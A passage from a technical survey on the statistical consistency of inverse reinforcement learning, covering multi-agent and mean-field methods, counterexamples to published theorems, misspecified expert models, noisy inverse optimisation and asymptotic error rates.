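The paper's algorithm, MA-AIRL, doesn't solve the pseudolikelihood equation. It trains one discriminator per agent, in the same way as AIRL, and uses importance sampling in place of the partition functions. Each agent's reward estimate can depend on the agent's action, so AIRL's guarantee for state-only rewards doesn't carry over.

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated two-dimensional environments. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In competitive keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target while an adversary tries to identify the target and block the way. The team trained expert policies on the true rewards, recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps each, and measured how strongly the learned rewards correlated with the true ones across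 trajectories. They compared the algorithm with MA-GAIL, an adversarial imitation method whose discriminator should become uninformative as training succeeds.

| Keep-away | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, agent | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| Rank correlation, adversary | 0.653 | 0.907 |
| Linear correlation, agent | 0.497 | 0.720 |
| Linear correlation, adversary | 0.392 | 0.667 |

MA-AIRL also had higher correlations in the cooperative tasks, where MA-GAIL's linear correlations were 0.556 and 0.612. In navigation, MA-AIRL's policies earned an average return of −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −43.2 for the experts.

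These results suggest that the learned rewards contain information about the true ones, but they don't test consistency, because the number of demonstrations was fixed. The paper plots correlation against training time, which shows the effect of more computing rather than more data. Correlation also ignores scale, so an estimate that converged to half of θ* would get a perfect score. The experts came from a reinforcement learning algorithm, with no check that their joint behaviour was the equilibrium in the theorem.

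### Very large populations

With hundreds of agents, even the pseudolikelihood becomes impractical. A mean-field game replaces the other agents with their distribution over states. All agents are identical, and each agent's reward r(s, a, μₜ; θ) depends on its own state and action and on the population distribution μₜ at that step. This describes, for example, commuters who care how crowded each road is but not who is on it.

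An equilibrium now requires that each agent's policy be a best response to the sequence of population distributions, and that the population produce that sequence when everyone follows the policy.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, use the version in which agents always maximise expected reward, with no entropy bonus. They estimate the population distribution μ̂ from how often each state appears in the demonstrations, and define

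L(θ) = (average return of the demonstrations) − (highest expected return of any policy)

where both returns use the reward with parameter θ and the population μ̂. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the trajectories are independent draws from an equilibrium at θ*. The claim is that, with probability 1 as n goes to infinity, the equation L(θ) = 0 has a root equal to θ*.

The proof first uses the law of large numbers to show that μ̂ converges to the true population distribution. In the limit, L(θ) = 0 exactly when the expert's behaviour is an equilibrium for the reward with parameter θ. This condition holds at θ*, so θ* is a root of L in the limit.

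This shows that θ* is among the roots in the limit, but not that it is the only one. If the reward is the same for every state, action and population, all policies earn the same return, so L is zero whatever the expert did. L is also zero for twice the true reward. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell had already pointed out in *Computational Rationalization* (2011) that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour look rational. The reward model in the 2022 experiments was a neural network with two hidden layers, which can represent a constant by setting its output weights to zero. Chen and colleagues accept that several rewards may solve their problem and say that any of them will do, since each explains the demonstrations. That is reasonable for explaining behaviour, but it does not establish consistency.

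In a finite sample, the constant reward can be the only root. This can happen in a simplified version of Left-Right, one of the paper's test problems. Everyone starts in the centre, moves left or right, and then receives a reward of −θ times the share of the population on their side. Let θ* = 1. In equilibrium, half the population goes each way.

Suppose 52% of the demonstrations go left. Their average cost is θ(0.52² + 0.48²) = 0.5008θ, but for positive θ an agent facing this estimated population would incur only 0.48θ by going right, so L(θ) = −0.0208θ. When θ is negative, agents prefer crowds, so the best response is to go left and L(θ) = −0.0192|θ|. The only root is θ = 0. The same happens for any uneven split, and the probability of an exactly even split goes to zero as n grows. With the exact population distribution, L is zero for every θ, so the equation contains no information about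 θ. The theorem is therefore true at the limit but false for nearly every finite sample.

The algorithm they run is different again. The best response isn't differentiable in θ, so they replace it with a policy that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), and set β = 1 in the experiments. This rules out the constant reward in some cases but introduces an arbitrary scale. In the two-action example with an expert who always chooses action 1, the smoothed objective is θ − θe^θ/(1 + e^θ) = θ/(1 + e^θ), which has its maximum at θ ≈ 1.28. The estimate is 1.28 whether the true θ is 0.1 or 100. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so no method could recover the size of θ from them, but here the choice of β determines the size of the estimate.

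A guarantee about behaviour avoids these problems. Waugh and colleagues study games where the payoffs are linear in known features, and measure regret, which is how much a player could gain by changing its actions according to some rule. They choose predicted behaviour that has no more regret than the observed behaviour under any weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted behaviour's regret under the true weights is then close to that of the players' real behaviour, once the number of observations exceeds

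(2/ε²) log(2 × rules × features / δ)

where ε sets the accuracy. In their example, seven drivers each choose one of four routes and care about four features of the trip. There are 84 rules of the form "take route y whenever you would have taken route x", so for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is about 1,900 observations, although the game has over 16,000 outcomes. The bound doesn't require the weights to be identifiable, because it concerns only what the players would do.

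### A partition function made of demonstrations

In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add the entropy bonus, so each agent follows the soft-optimal policy for the equilibrium population. The population distribution depends on θ and usually has no explicit formula, so computing the exact likelihood would require solving for a new equilibrium at every candidate θ.

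They make two substitutions. They replace the population distribution with its empirical estimate μ̂, as in the 2022 paper, and they replace the partition function with a sum over the demonstrations. Writing Rᵢ(θ) for the total reward of demonstration i given μ̂, the objective becomes

L̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ(θ) − log Σᵢ exp(Rᵢ(θ))

Their Theorem 4 assumes independent trajectories from a unique equilibrium and a differentiable reward. The claimed result is that, with probability 1 as n goes to infinity, the derivative of L̂ has a root that maximises the original likelihood objective.

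The second substitution breaks the estimator. By Jensen's inequality, the log of the average of exp(Rᵢ) is at least the average of Rᵢ. The sum is n times the average, which gives

L̂(θ) ≤ −log n

with equality only when every demonstration has the same total reward. A constant reward achieves this for any data, so if the family contains one, it is a global maximum. The objective penalises any reward that distinguishes between the demonstrations.

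In the two-action example, the derivative of L̂ is

p̂ − p̂e^θ / (p̂e^θ + 1 − p̂)

For any p̂ strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero only at θ = 0. The true value is θ = ln 3, where the derivative with p̂ = 0.75 is 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15. The two-action example is a mean-field game whose reward does not depend on the population. It satisfies the theorem's hypotheses, so the theorem is false as stated.

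The proof miscounts repeated trajectories. Each of the n demonstrations should have weight 1/n in the average reward, but the proof weights each one by the share of the sample that has the same trajectory and still sums over all n. If three of four demonstrations show action 1, the weights are 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 2.5 instead of 1. The proof then equates the probability of a trajectory with exp(R) divided by the sum over demonstrations, which would be right only if that sum contained each possible trajectory once.

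This suggests repairing the sum by counting each distinct trajectory in the data once. In the two-action example, once both actions have appeared, the sum is 1 + e^θ, the correct partition function. The repair also works for any finite deterministic problem with a fixed starting state, because every possible trajectory eventually appears. But with two actions and 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ action sequences, so nearly all the trajectories in a realistic sample are distinct and the repaired sum is almost the same as the original. With continuous actions, no two trajectories are identical, so the repair changes nothing.

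When outcomes are random, even the original objective has the wrong target, because it uses the trajectory-level model that failed in the earlier gamble.

### What replacing the population with an estimate achieves

The first substitution is sound and supports a correct theorem. Given μ̂, the analyst solves the soft recursion with the reward r(s, a, μ̂ₜ; θ) and maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions. Suppose there are finitely many states, actions and steps, the reward and the known transition probabilities are continuous in the population distribution, and the reward is differentiable in θ. The log-policy is then jointly continuous in θ and μ, so the earlier argument for estimated transitions also works for μ̂. If θ* is identifiable and an interior point, the score equation has roots that converge to θ* with probability 1.

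This version doesn't require a unique equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, μ̂ shows which one the population is in, as long as all the demonstrations come from the same one.

Identifiability is a strong requirement here because the demonstrations cover agents' responses to only one sequence of population distributions. Suppose 70% of a population is always on the left and 30% on the right, and an agent's reward is −θ₁ times the share of people on its side, minus θ₂ if it is on the left. The reward for being on the left is then 0.4θ₁ + θ₂ lower than for being on the right. The demonstrations can determine this sum, but not whether agents dislike crowds or the left. If a policy change moved half the population to the right, the two explanations would give different predictions.

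### Experiments with the adversarial version

MF-AIRL, the algorithm in the 2021 paper, uses importance sampling with a policy that adapts during training. It never computes the sum over demonstrations, so the flaw in Theorem 4 does not affect it. However, the open questions about adversarial IRL apply to MF-AIRL.

Chen and colleagues tested MF-AIRL on five simulated games: firms investing in product quality, the spread of malware, a virus infection, rock-paper-scissors and Left-Right. They computed an equilibrium for the true reward and sampled 50-step trajectories from it. They compared MF-AIRL with the 2022 method and with an older method that treats the whole population as a single decision maker. In the harder of their two main tests, they trained each method on 100 trajectories, changed the dynamics, and computed the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward in the new equilibrium.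 The table gives the KL divergence from the expert's policy to that soft-optimal policy, summed over all steps and states and averaged over ten runs.

| Game | MF-AIRL | 2022 method | Single decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 |
| Virus | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| Left-Right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

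MF-AIRL came closest to the expert in every game, though by small margins in three of them. The totals cover many decisions, so 6.11 in rock-paper-scissors is about 0.04 per step and state.

Changing the dynamics makes this a better test of the reward than imitation in the original game, because some rewards that fit the demonstrations would fail it, but it still measures behaviour. When the authors varied the number of demonstrations under the original dynamics, MF-AIRL's policy approached the expert's faster than the others did. In Left-Right, though, even perfect imitation would give no information about the weight on crowding. By symmetry, choosing at random is an equilibrium whatever that weight is, so a constant reward would reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly.

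The paper's other measure, expected return under the true reward, is even less suitable. In the investment game, MF-AIRL's policy earned −35.19, more than the expert's −35.87. The expert gives up some reward for entropy, so a policy can earn more by differing from the expert's.

### Mean-field work since 2025

More recent papers have mostly moved from adversarial training towards min-max IRL, which has a convex loss for linear rewards. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) allows a much larger family of rewards, a space of functions generated by a kernel (a measure of similarity between situations). Because several rewards in this space may explain the same demonstrations, the method selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's features. The main guarantee is about behaviour, namely that this policy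 and the expert's population distribution together form an equilibrium.

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, study populations whose distribution is constant over time and whose agents care about their long-run average reward. They describe their analysis as establishing the consistency of gradient-based procedures, but they assume that the analyst knows the expert's population distribution and average features exactly. For linear rewards, they prove that gradient descent converges to the minimiser of the loss, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, but the result doesn't involve the number of trajectories.

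They note that both quantities have consistent estimators. If the loss has a unique finite minimiser, convexity implies that the minimiser computed from estimates converges to it. For a soft-optimal expert, this minimiser contains the true reward weights, so a consistency theorem should be provable.

However, the two conditions in that argument are hard to satisfy. Alkır and colleagues define the expert's equilibrium without an entropy bonus. If some action is strictly worse than the alternatives, any policy that matches the expert's average features must avoid it. The loss then has no finite minimiser, as in the earlier examples where the features lay on the edge of the achievable set.

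Uniqueness depends on a spanning condition, which requires the features, the transition probabilities and the state indicators to vary independently enough across state-action pairs. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 19 independent differences between pairs, and the transitions and state indicators account for 18 of them, so the condition allows at most one feature. It also rules out any feature that depends only on the state. The method requires the policy to reproduce the expert's population distribution, and the multipliers that enforce this act like an extra reward for each state, which can offset the feature's weight. Since the population distribution is fixed, a penalty for being in a crowded state depends only on the state, so the condition excludes it, although its weight is often what the analyst of a mean-field game most wants to know.

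## What does the estimate converge to when the assumptions are wrong?

The consistency results so far mostly assume that the expert follows the soft-optimal policy for some θ*, and that the analyst knows the discount factor and has independent trajectories from that one expert. When an assumption fails, the estimate usually still converges, and we can often calculate its limit.

### The closest distribution in the family

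White (1982) gives the general result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* and credits Berk and Huber with raising the question earlier. Let g be the true distribution of trajectories, which may differ from p(τ; θ) for every θ. If a unique θ° minimizes the KL divergence from g to p(τ; θ), then under regularity conditions the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to θ°.

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short argument. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood at θ converges to

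E[log p(τ; θ)] = E[log g(τ)] − KL(g, p(·; θ))

where both expectations are over trajectories from g. The first term on the right doesn't depend on θ, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the KL divergence.

If the analyst has the right transition probabilities, this divergence is a sum over states, as in the proof for finite decision processes, with each state weighted by how often the expert visits it. The fit is therefore best where the expert spends the most time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that min-max IRL minimises the same divergence in the limit, so switching between the methods doesn't avoid the problem. The limit of 0.294 for the trajectory-level model in the gamble is an example of White's result.

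White notes that the limit may not be the parameter of interest. This is a concern in IRL because any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. An unrestricted reward family can therefore fit such an expert perfectly even if the expert isn't soft-optimal for its true reward. The recovered reward can then be wrong even though the divergence is zero and the predictions in the original environment are exact.

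### An expert who discounts more steeply

Suppose the expert chooses between a reward of 1 now and a prize worth θ two steps later, with no other choices in between. The true value is θ* = 4 and the expert's discount factor is 0.5. The prize is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the expert, so the expert waits for it half the time.

The analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The model predicts waiting half the time only when 0.81θ = 1, so the estimate converges to θ° ≈ 1.23, less than a third of the true value. Because the model fits perfectly at this value, no amount of data from this choice would reveal the mistake.

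It would show up if the delay changed. If we offer the prize immediately, against a sure reward of 2, the expert takes the prize with probability 0.88, but the fitted model predicts 0.32.

Now suppose half the demonstrations have a delay of one step and half a delay of two. No θ fits both. The score equation is

0.9 × [0.731 − σ(0.9θ − 1)] + 0.81 × [0.5 − σ(0.81θ − 1)] = 0

where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x), and 0.731 and 0.5 are the expert's probabilities of waiting. Its root is θ° ≈ 1.75, where the model predicts 0.64 and 0.60. If 90% of the demonstrations have the longer delay, the limit is 1.34 instead. With a correct model, the mix of situations affects only the precision of the estimate, but with a wrong one it changes the limit.

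The analyst can check the model by fitting the two delays separately. A correct model would give the same estimate of θ for both, but here the estimates are 2.22 and 1.23. The analyst could also estimate the discount factor, because γθ = 2 and γ²θ = 1 have only one solution, γ = 0.5 and θ = 4. This works only because the same prize appears at two delays.

### Which errors does IRL tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a wrong model of the expert still leads to a usable reward. They assume unlimited data and count a learned reward as usable if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

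For the soft-optimal model, they prove that the ranking is guaranteed only if the analyst's sole mistake is the entropy weight, which rescales the reward without changing the ranking. If the model assumes that the expert always acts optimally, any error removes the guarantee, even by the weaker standard.

The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust to misspecification. In this model, the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the ordinary optimal value, without an entropy bonus. An analyst who uses it recovers the right optimal policies whenever the real expert gives every action positive probability and the best actions the highest probability, but may still rank the other policies incorrectly.

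The soft-optimal model lacks this property because a soft-optimal expert may prefer a suboptimal action that keeps options open. In the earlier example, the expert can stop for a reward, now θ, or move on and choose between 1 and 0. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 values moving on at 1, so if θ* = 0.8, it stops with probability 0.45. An analyst who assumes soft-optimality thinks the expert values moving on at 1.31, so the estimate converges to 0.8 + 0.31 = 1.11. Stopping is the best choice under the fitted reward, but moving on is better under the true reward.

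Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are harder to tolerate. The 2022 paper proves that either error removes the guarantee of getting the right optimal policies, but suggests that small errors would probably do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find no general guarantee that small errors do little harm. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when the rankings are opposite. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. With any error in the discount factor, however small, the distance between the true and recovered rewards cannot be bounded below 0.5 for every true reward, as long as actions affect the next state in at least one state. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities.

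The proof for the discount factor uses loans like the one in the identifiability example. Suppose an agent can go directly to its destination for zero reward, or take a detour with a reward of 90 + θ on the first step and −100 on the second. The analyst knows everything except θ and the discount factor, which the analyst assumes is 0.90 when the expert's is 0.89. If the true value of θ is θ*, the detour is worth θ* + 90 − 89 = θ* + 1 to the expert, but in the analyst's model it is worth θ + 90 − 90 = θ. The estimate therefore converges to θ* + 1. If θ* = −0.5, the limit is 0.5, which has the wrong sign.

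The bias is the discount error, 0.01, times the size of the repayment, 100. A larger loan would increase the bias, so no bound can hold for all rewards. But Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst case. If the parameters are identifiable and lie in a closed and bounded set, and the policy varies continuously, θ° approaches θ* as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. In the prize example, an analyst who assumed 0.51 instead of 0.5 would get 3.84 instead of 4. So the analyst needs some reason to believe that the true reward contains no large, nearly neutral loans.

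For transition probabilities, their example is a grid where the reward depends on the direction in which the agent actually moves. When the ground is slippery, trying to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so an expert acting on slippery ground behaves identically under both. An analyst who thinks the ground isn't slippery expects every attempt to go straight right. This analyst needs to know which reward is true, because the first favours going right and the second does not.

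The 2024 paper also shows that small errors in the predicted policy can correspond to large errors in the reward. In the two-action example, θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 imply opposite preferences, but the probability of action 1 is 50.25% under the first and 49.75% under the second. Fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't prevent this, since almost all of a large reward may be a shaping term.

These theorems don't establish how often large errors occur in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) that used several models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. This gives some reason to think improving the model of the expert is worthwhile, even though it will never be exactly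 right.

### When the decision rule is unknown too

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can't determine both an expert's reward and the expert's decision rule. If so, estimating the decision rule along with the reward doesn't remove the need for assumptions about the rule. The paper calls the decision rule a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

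In the two-action example, suppose the analyst allows the entropy weight α to be negative, which describes an expert who tends to choose the worse action. The data determine only θ/α = ln 3, so an expert with α = 1 and θ = ln 3, who likes action 1, fits the data exactly as well as one with α = −1 and θ = −ln 3, who dislikes it. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one remains when the analyst observes the expert in more environments, because changing the signs of both α and the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged in every environment.

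Preferring simple explanations does not rule out strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the policy's own shortest program can't be much longer than that of any pair that explains it. A few extra lines turn the policy's program into a planner that returns the policy whatever the reward, and we can pair this planner with a reward of zero. This pair is close to the simplest possible explanation, even though a reward of zero means that the person wants nothing.

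Another explanation of nearly minimal length pairs a planner that maximizes only the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so favoring short explanations can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

What counts as "a few extra lines" depends on the programming language, and the theorem assumes a language in which these operations are short. That seems reasonable for ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation we would consider correct is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence about human biases, such as the way irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and about how much people disagree over what is rational.

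They conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observations can't supply. One possible assumption is that people choose well, or in a known way, on some tasks. Suppose the expert chooses an action we know is worth 1 over one we know is worth 0 with probability 0.622. Then 1/α = ln(0.622/0.378) ≈ 0.5, so α = 2. If the expert makes other decisions in the same way, the choices in the two-action example imply θ* = 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20, so its sign is known. The weak point is the assumption that the planner stays the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that this approach has significant practical difficulties.

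Another reply is to use information beyond behaviour, such as the decision procedure that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win his money and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want him to win and infer from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. We would still need to know what the procedure's variables represent, which would be difficult to determine in a human brain.

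### An optimal expert and a noisy recording

Sometimes the expert acts optimally but the actions are recorded with error. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, study this case for an expert who solves a convex optimisation problem under changing conditions. They prove that earlier estimators by Keshavarz and colleagues and by Bertsimas and colleagues are inconsistent. These estimators choose the parameters under which the recorded actions come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions.

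For example, suppose a driver chooses a speed x to maximise ux − θx²/2, where u is the known urgency of the trip and θ is the driver's dislike of speed. The best speed is u/θ. Let the true value of θ be θ* = 2, and let u be 2 or 4 with equal probability, so the driver chooses speeds of 1 and 2. The recorded speed y is the chosen speed plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

The optimal action x satisfies u − θx = 0. The earlier kind of method replaces x with the recorded action y and minimises the average of (u − θy)². This penalises large values of θ, because θ multiplies the noise in y. Aswani and colleagues instead minimise the average squared distance between the recorded action and the optimal action, (y − u/θ)², so the noise adds the same amount at every θ.

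| Method | Limit of θ̂ |
|---|---|
| Smallest violation of the optimality condition | 1.43 |
| Soft-optimal model with entropy weight 1 | 1.84 |
| Smallest distance to the optimal action | 2.00 |

In the second row, the analyst treats the recording errors as randomness in the driver's choices. For this reward, the soft-optimal policy is a normal distribution with mean u/θ and variance 1/θ. At θ = 2 its variance is 0.5, which is too small to match the data, so the fit lowers θ to increase it. If the analyst also estimates the entropy weight, the variance can adjust separately from the mean, and the estimate converges to 2 again. So a wrong explanation of the noise doesn't always prevent consistency.

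Aswani and colleagues prove that their estimator converges to the true parameter if the model is right. If the model is wrong, its predictions converge to the best the model allows, measured by squared error instead of KL divergence. However, they also prove that computing the estimator is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their enumeration method is practical for up to four or five parameters.

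Linear-quadratic control is a more structured setting, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the expert minimises a quadratic cost. The unknown part of the cost is a matrix Q that weights deviations of the state. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) uses the same idea as Aswani and colleagues, choosing the Q whose optimal trajectories are closest on average to the noisy recordings. It shows that the sample version of this problem is statistically consistent.

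That calculation treats the starting state as known, so errors in recording it can bias the estimate. Suppose an agent starts at x and chooses a correction u to minimize u² + q(x + u)². The best correction is −qx/(1 + q), which is −0.75x if q = 3. If x has variance 1 and the analyst records it with noise of variance 0.25, regressing the correction on the recorded x gives a slope of −0.6 in the limit. The estimate of q therefore converges to 1.5, half the true value.

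In *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, Zhang and Ringh (2022) allow costs that reward some deviations instead of penalising them. Their estimator solves a convex problem, and they prove that its optimum is unique, so there are no bad local optima and no choice between roots. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, and *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) extends it to discounted problems with noisy observations and no last step.

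### One long trajectory

The estimate usually stays consistent when an analyst has a single recording of one expert instead of many independent recordings. Suppose the process has finitely many states and actions and no last step, and the expert can get from every state to every other. Then the share of time spent on each state-action pair converges with probability 1 as the recording grows, wherever it starts. These shares can replace the frequencies across trajectories in the earlier proof for finite processes, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

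*A general asymptotic theory for time-series models* (Ling and McAleer) proves strong consistency for a broad class of estimators, including maximum likelihood. It assumes that the series is stationary, meaning its distribution doesn't change over time, and ergodic, meaning long-run averages along a single recording equal averages over many. *Misspecified models with dependent observations* (White and Domowitz, 1982) extends the study of wrong models to data of this kind. In the finite process, the estimate's limit minimises the KL divergence between the expert's policy and the model's, with each state weighted by the share of time spent in it.

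The argument fails if the expert can enter part of the environment and never leave. A single recording then contains only a limited number of choices from the states left behind, and a parameter that affects only those choices stays uncertain no matter how long the recording is. The argument also fails if the expert is still learning, because there is no fixed policy to estimate.

### Several experts, or only the successes

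Pooling experts with different rewards changes the limit. In the two-action example, let half the demonstrations come from an expert with θ = 0 and half from one with θ = 4. They take action 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.982, so the pooled share converges to 0.741 and the estimate to 1.05, which is neither expert's reward nor their average of 2. Because the probability flattens out as θ grows, the strength of the second expert's preference has little effect on the pooled share.

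If the analyst knows who made each demonstration, fitting each expert separately restores consistency, as long as the number of demonstrations from each expert grows. Without labels, the analyst can fit a mixture model, which estimates several rewards and the share of experts with each. One choice per trajectory isn't enough, since a single observed share can't determine two rewards and a mixing proportion. With three independent choices per trajectory, the frequencies of zero, one, two and three choices of action 1 determine all three numbers, apart from which expert we call the first.

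Keeping only successful trajectories can bias the estimate in either direction. In the earlier gamble with θ* = ln 3, the expert gambles 75% of the time and wins half of those gambles. If the lost gambles are deleted before the analyst sees the data, the safe choices (25% of the original trajectories) and the wins (37.5%) remain. The share of gambles is then 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, and the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 instead of 1.10. If only the wins remain, every trajectory shows a gamble and the estimate is infinite.

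An analyst who knows the selection rule can sometimes correct for it by using the probability of each trajectory given that it survived. When only the losses are missing, the share of gambles among the survivors should be

½e^θ / (½e^θ + 1) = e^θ / (e^θ + 2)

Setting this share to 0.6 gives e^θ = 3, the true value. When only winning trajectories remain in the data, the share is 1 for every θ, so no correction can recover θ without a count of the deleted trajectories.

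Selecting demonstrations by starting state doesn't harm maximum-likelihood IRL as long as the remaining data still identify θ, because the selection doesn't change how the expert acts in each state. For min-max IRL, the analyst also has to compute the model's average features from the selected starting states.

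## How fast does the estimate converge?

Two consistent estimators can need very different amounts of data to get equally close to θ*. In the earlier gamble, maximum-likelihood and min-max IRL both converge to ln 3, but min-max IRL needs about five times as many trajectories for the same accuracy.

### Asymptotic normality

Suppose an estimator minimises the average of a loss ℓ(θ; τ) over the n trajectories. For maximum-likelihood IRL, the loss is minus the log-likelihood of one trajectory. Let θ° be the limit of the estimate, which equals θ* if the model is right. The average gradient is zero at θ̂, and expanding it around θ° gives

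0 ≈ (average of ∇ℓ(θ°; τᵢ)) + H(θ̂ − θ°)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ°. The error is therefore about −H⁻¹ times an average of n independent gradients with mean zero. By the central limit theorem,

√n(θ̂ − θ°) → N(0, H⁻¹GH⁻¹)

where G is the covariance matrix of a single trajectory's gradient. Statisticians call H⁻¹GH⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take the result from van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*. It requires a consistent estimate, a limit in the interior of the parameter space, a positive definite H and a loss that is smooth enough near θ° for the expansion to hold. A finite process with linear, identifiable rewards meets the last two conditions automatically.

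For maximum likelihood with a correct model, G and H both equal the Fisher information, so the sandwich reduces to the inverse of that matrix. In the two-action example with θ* = ln 3, the information is 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/16. The limiting variance is 16/3 ≈ 5.33, and the standard error is √(5.33/n), which is 0.23 for 100 trajectories and 0.023 for 10,000. (This describes the limiting distribution. In any finite sample there is a tiny chance that all the choices agree and θ̂ is infinite, so strictly speaking θ̂ has no variance.)

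If the model is wrong, G and H usually differ, and the inverse information can give a misleading standard error. In the earlier pool, half the experts have θ = 0 and half have θ = 4. If each trajectory consists of ten choices by one expert, and an analyst fits a single θ, the estimate converges to 1.05. With 100 trajectories, the inverse information gives a standard error of 0.07, but the sandwich gives 0.14. Ten choices by the same person contain less information about the pool than ten choices by different people, and only G reflects this. An analyst can estimate G from the sample covariance of the trajectories' gradients.

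### The cost of luck

In the gamble, which pays 2θ or 0 with equal probability, maximum-likelihood IRL uses only the share of trajectories in which the expert gambles (75% in the limit). Its score equation is the same as in the two-action example, so its limiting variance is also 5.33.

Min-max IRL solves e^θ / (1 + e^θ) = φ̄, where the feature is 2 for a win and 0 otherwise. The slope of the left side at ln 3 is 3/16, so H = 3/16 as before. The gradient of the loss for one trajectory is the model's average feature minus the observed feature, so G is the variance of the feature. The expert wins with probability 3/8, which gives

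G = 4 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/16

H⁻¹GH⁻¹ = (15/16) / (3/16)² ≈ 26.7

| Trajectories | Standard error, maximum likelihood | Standard error, min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.231 | 0.516 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.163 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.052 |

G has two parts. The expert's choice changes the expected feature by 1, which contributes a variance of 3/16. The coin then moves the feature 1 above or below its expected value in the 75% of trajectories where the expert gambles, which contributes 12/16. Maximum likelihood leaves out the second part because it compares each action with its expected consequences.

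The ratio of the two variances depends on how risky the gamble is. If the gamble wins with probability q and pays θ/q, so that it's still worth θ on average, the ratio is 4/q − 3. It is about 1.04 for q = 0.99 and 397 for q = 0.01. Min-max IRL is therefore a poor choice for studying people who buy lottery tickets, unless the recorded features are expected winnings instead of actual ones.

### Effective dimension

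Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difficulty of a min-max problem by its effective dimension,

d* = trace(ΣH⁻¹)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals in the expert's trajectories. For min-max IRL, Σ is the same as G. In large samples, the average value of (θ̂ − θ°)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ°) is about d*/n. This quantity is the squared error in the Hessian norm, the curvature-weighted distance mentioned at the start. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by about half as much, d*/(2n).

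When the model is right, d* splits in the same way as G in the gamble. The expert's choices contribute d, the number of parameters, and random outcomes contribute the rest. If the starting state and transitions are deterministic, d* = d. In the gamble, d is 1 and d* is 5. Maximum-likelihood IRL has effective dimension d even when outcomes are random, provided the model is right.

### A guarantee for finite samples

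Asymptotic normality doesn't tell the analyst when n is large enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem gives an explicit condition for min-max IRL. It makes these assumptions:

- The n trajectories are independent draws from one expert, who need not be soft-optimal, in a process with a fixed last step.
- Rewards are linear in θ, and θ is restricted to a ball around zero. From any step to the end, the total of the features is a vector of length at most B.
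- The Hessian H at θ°, the minimiser of the expected loss in the ball, has a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero.

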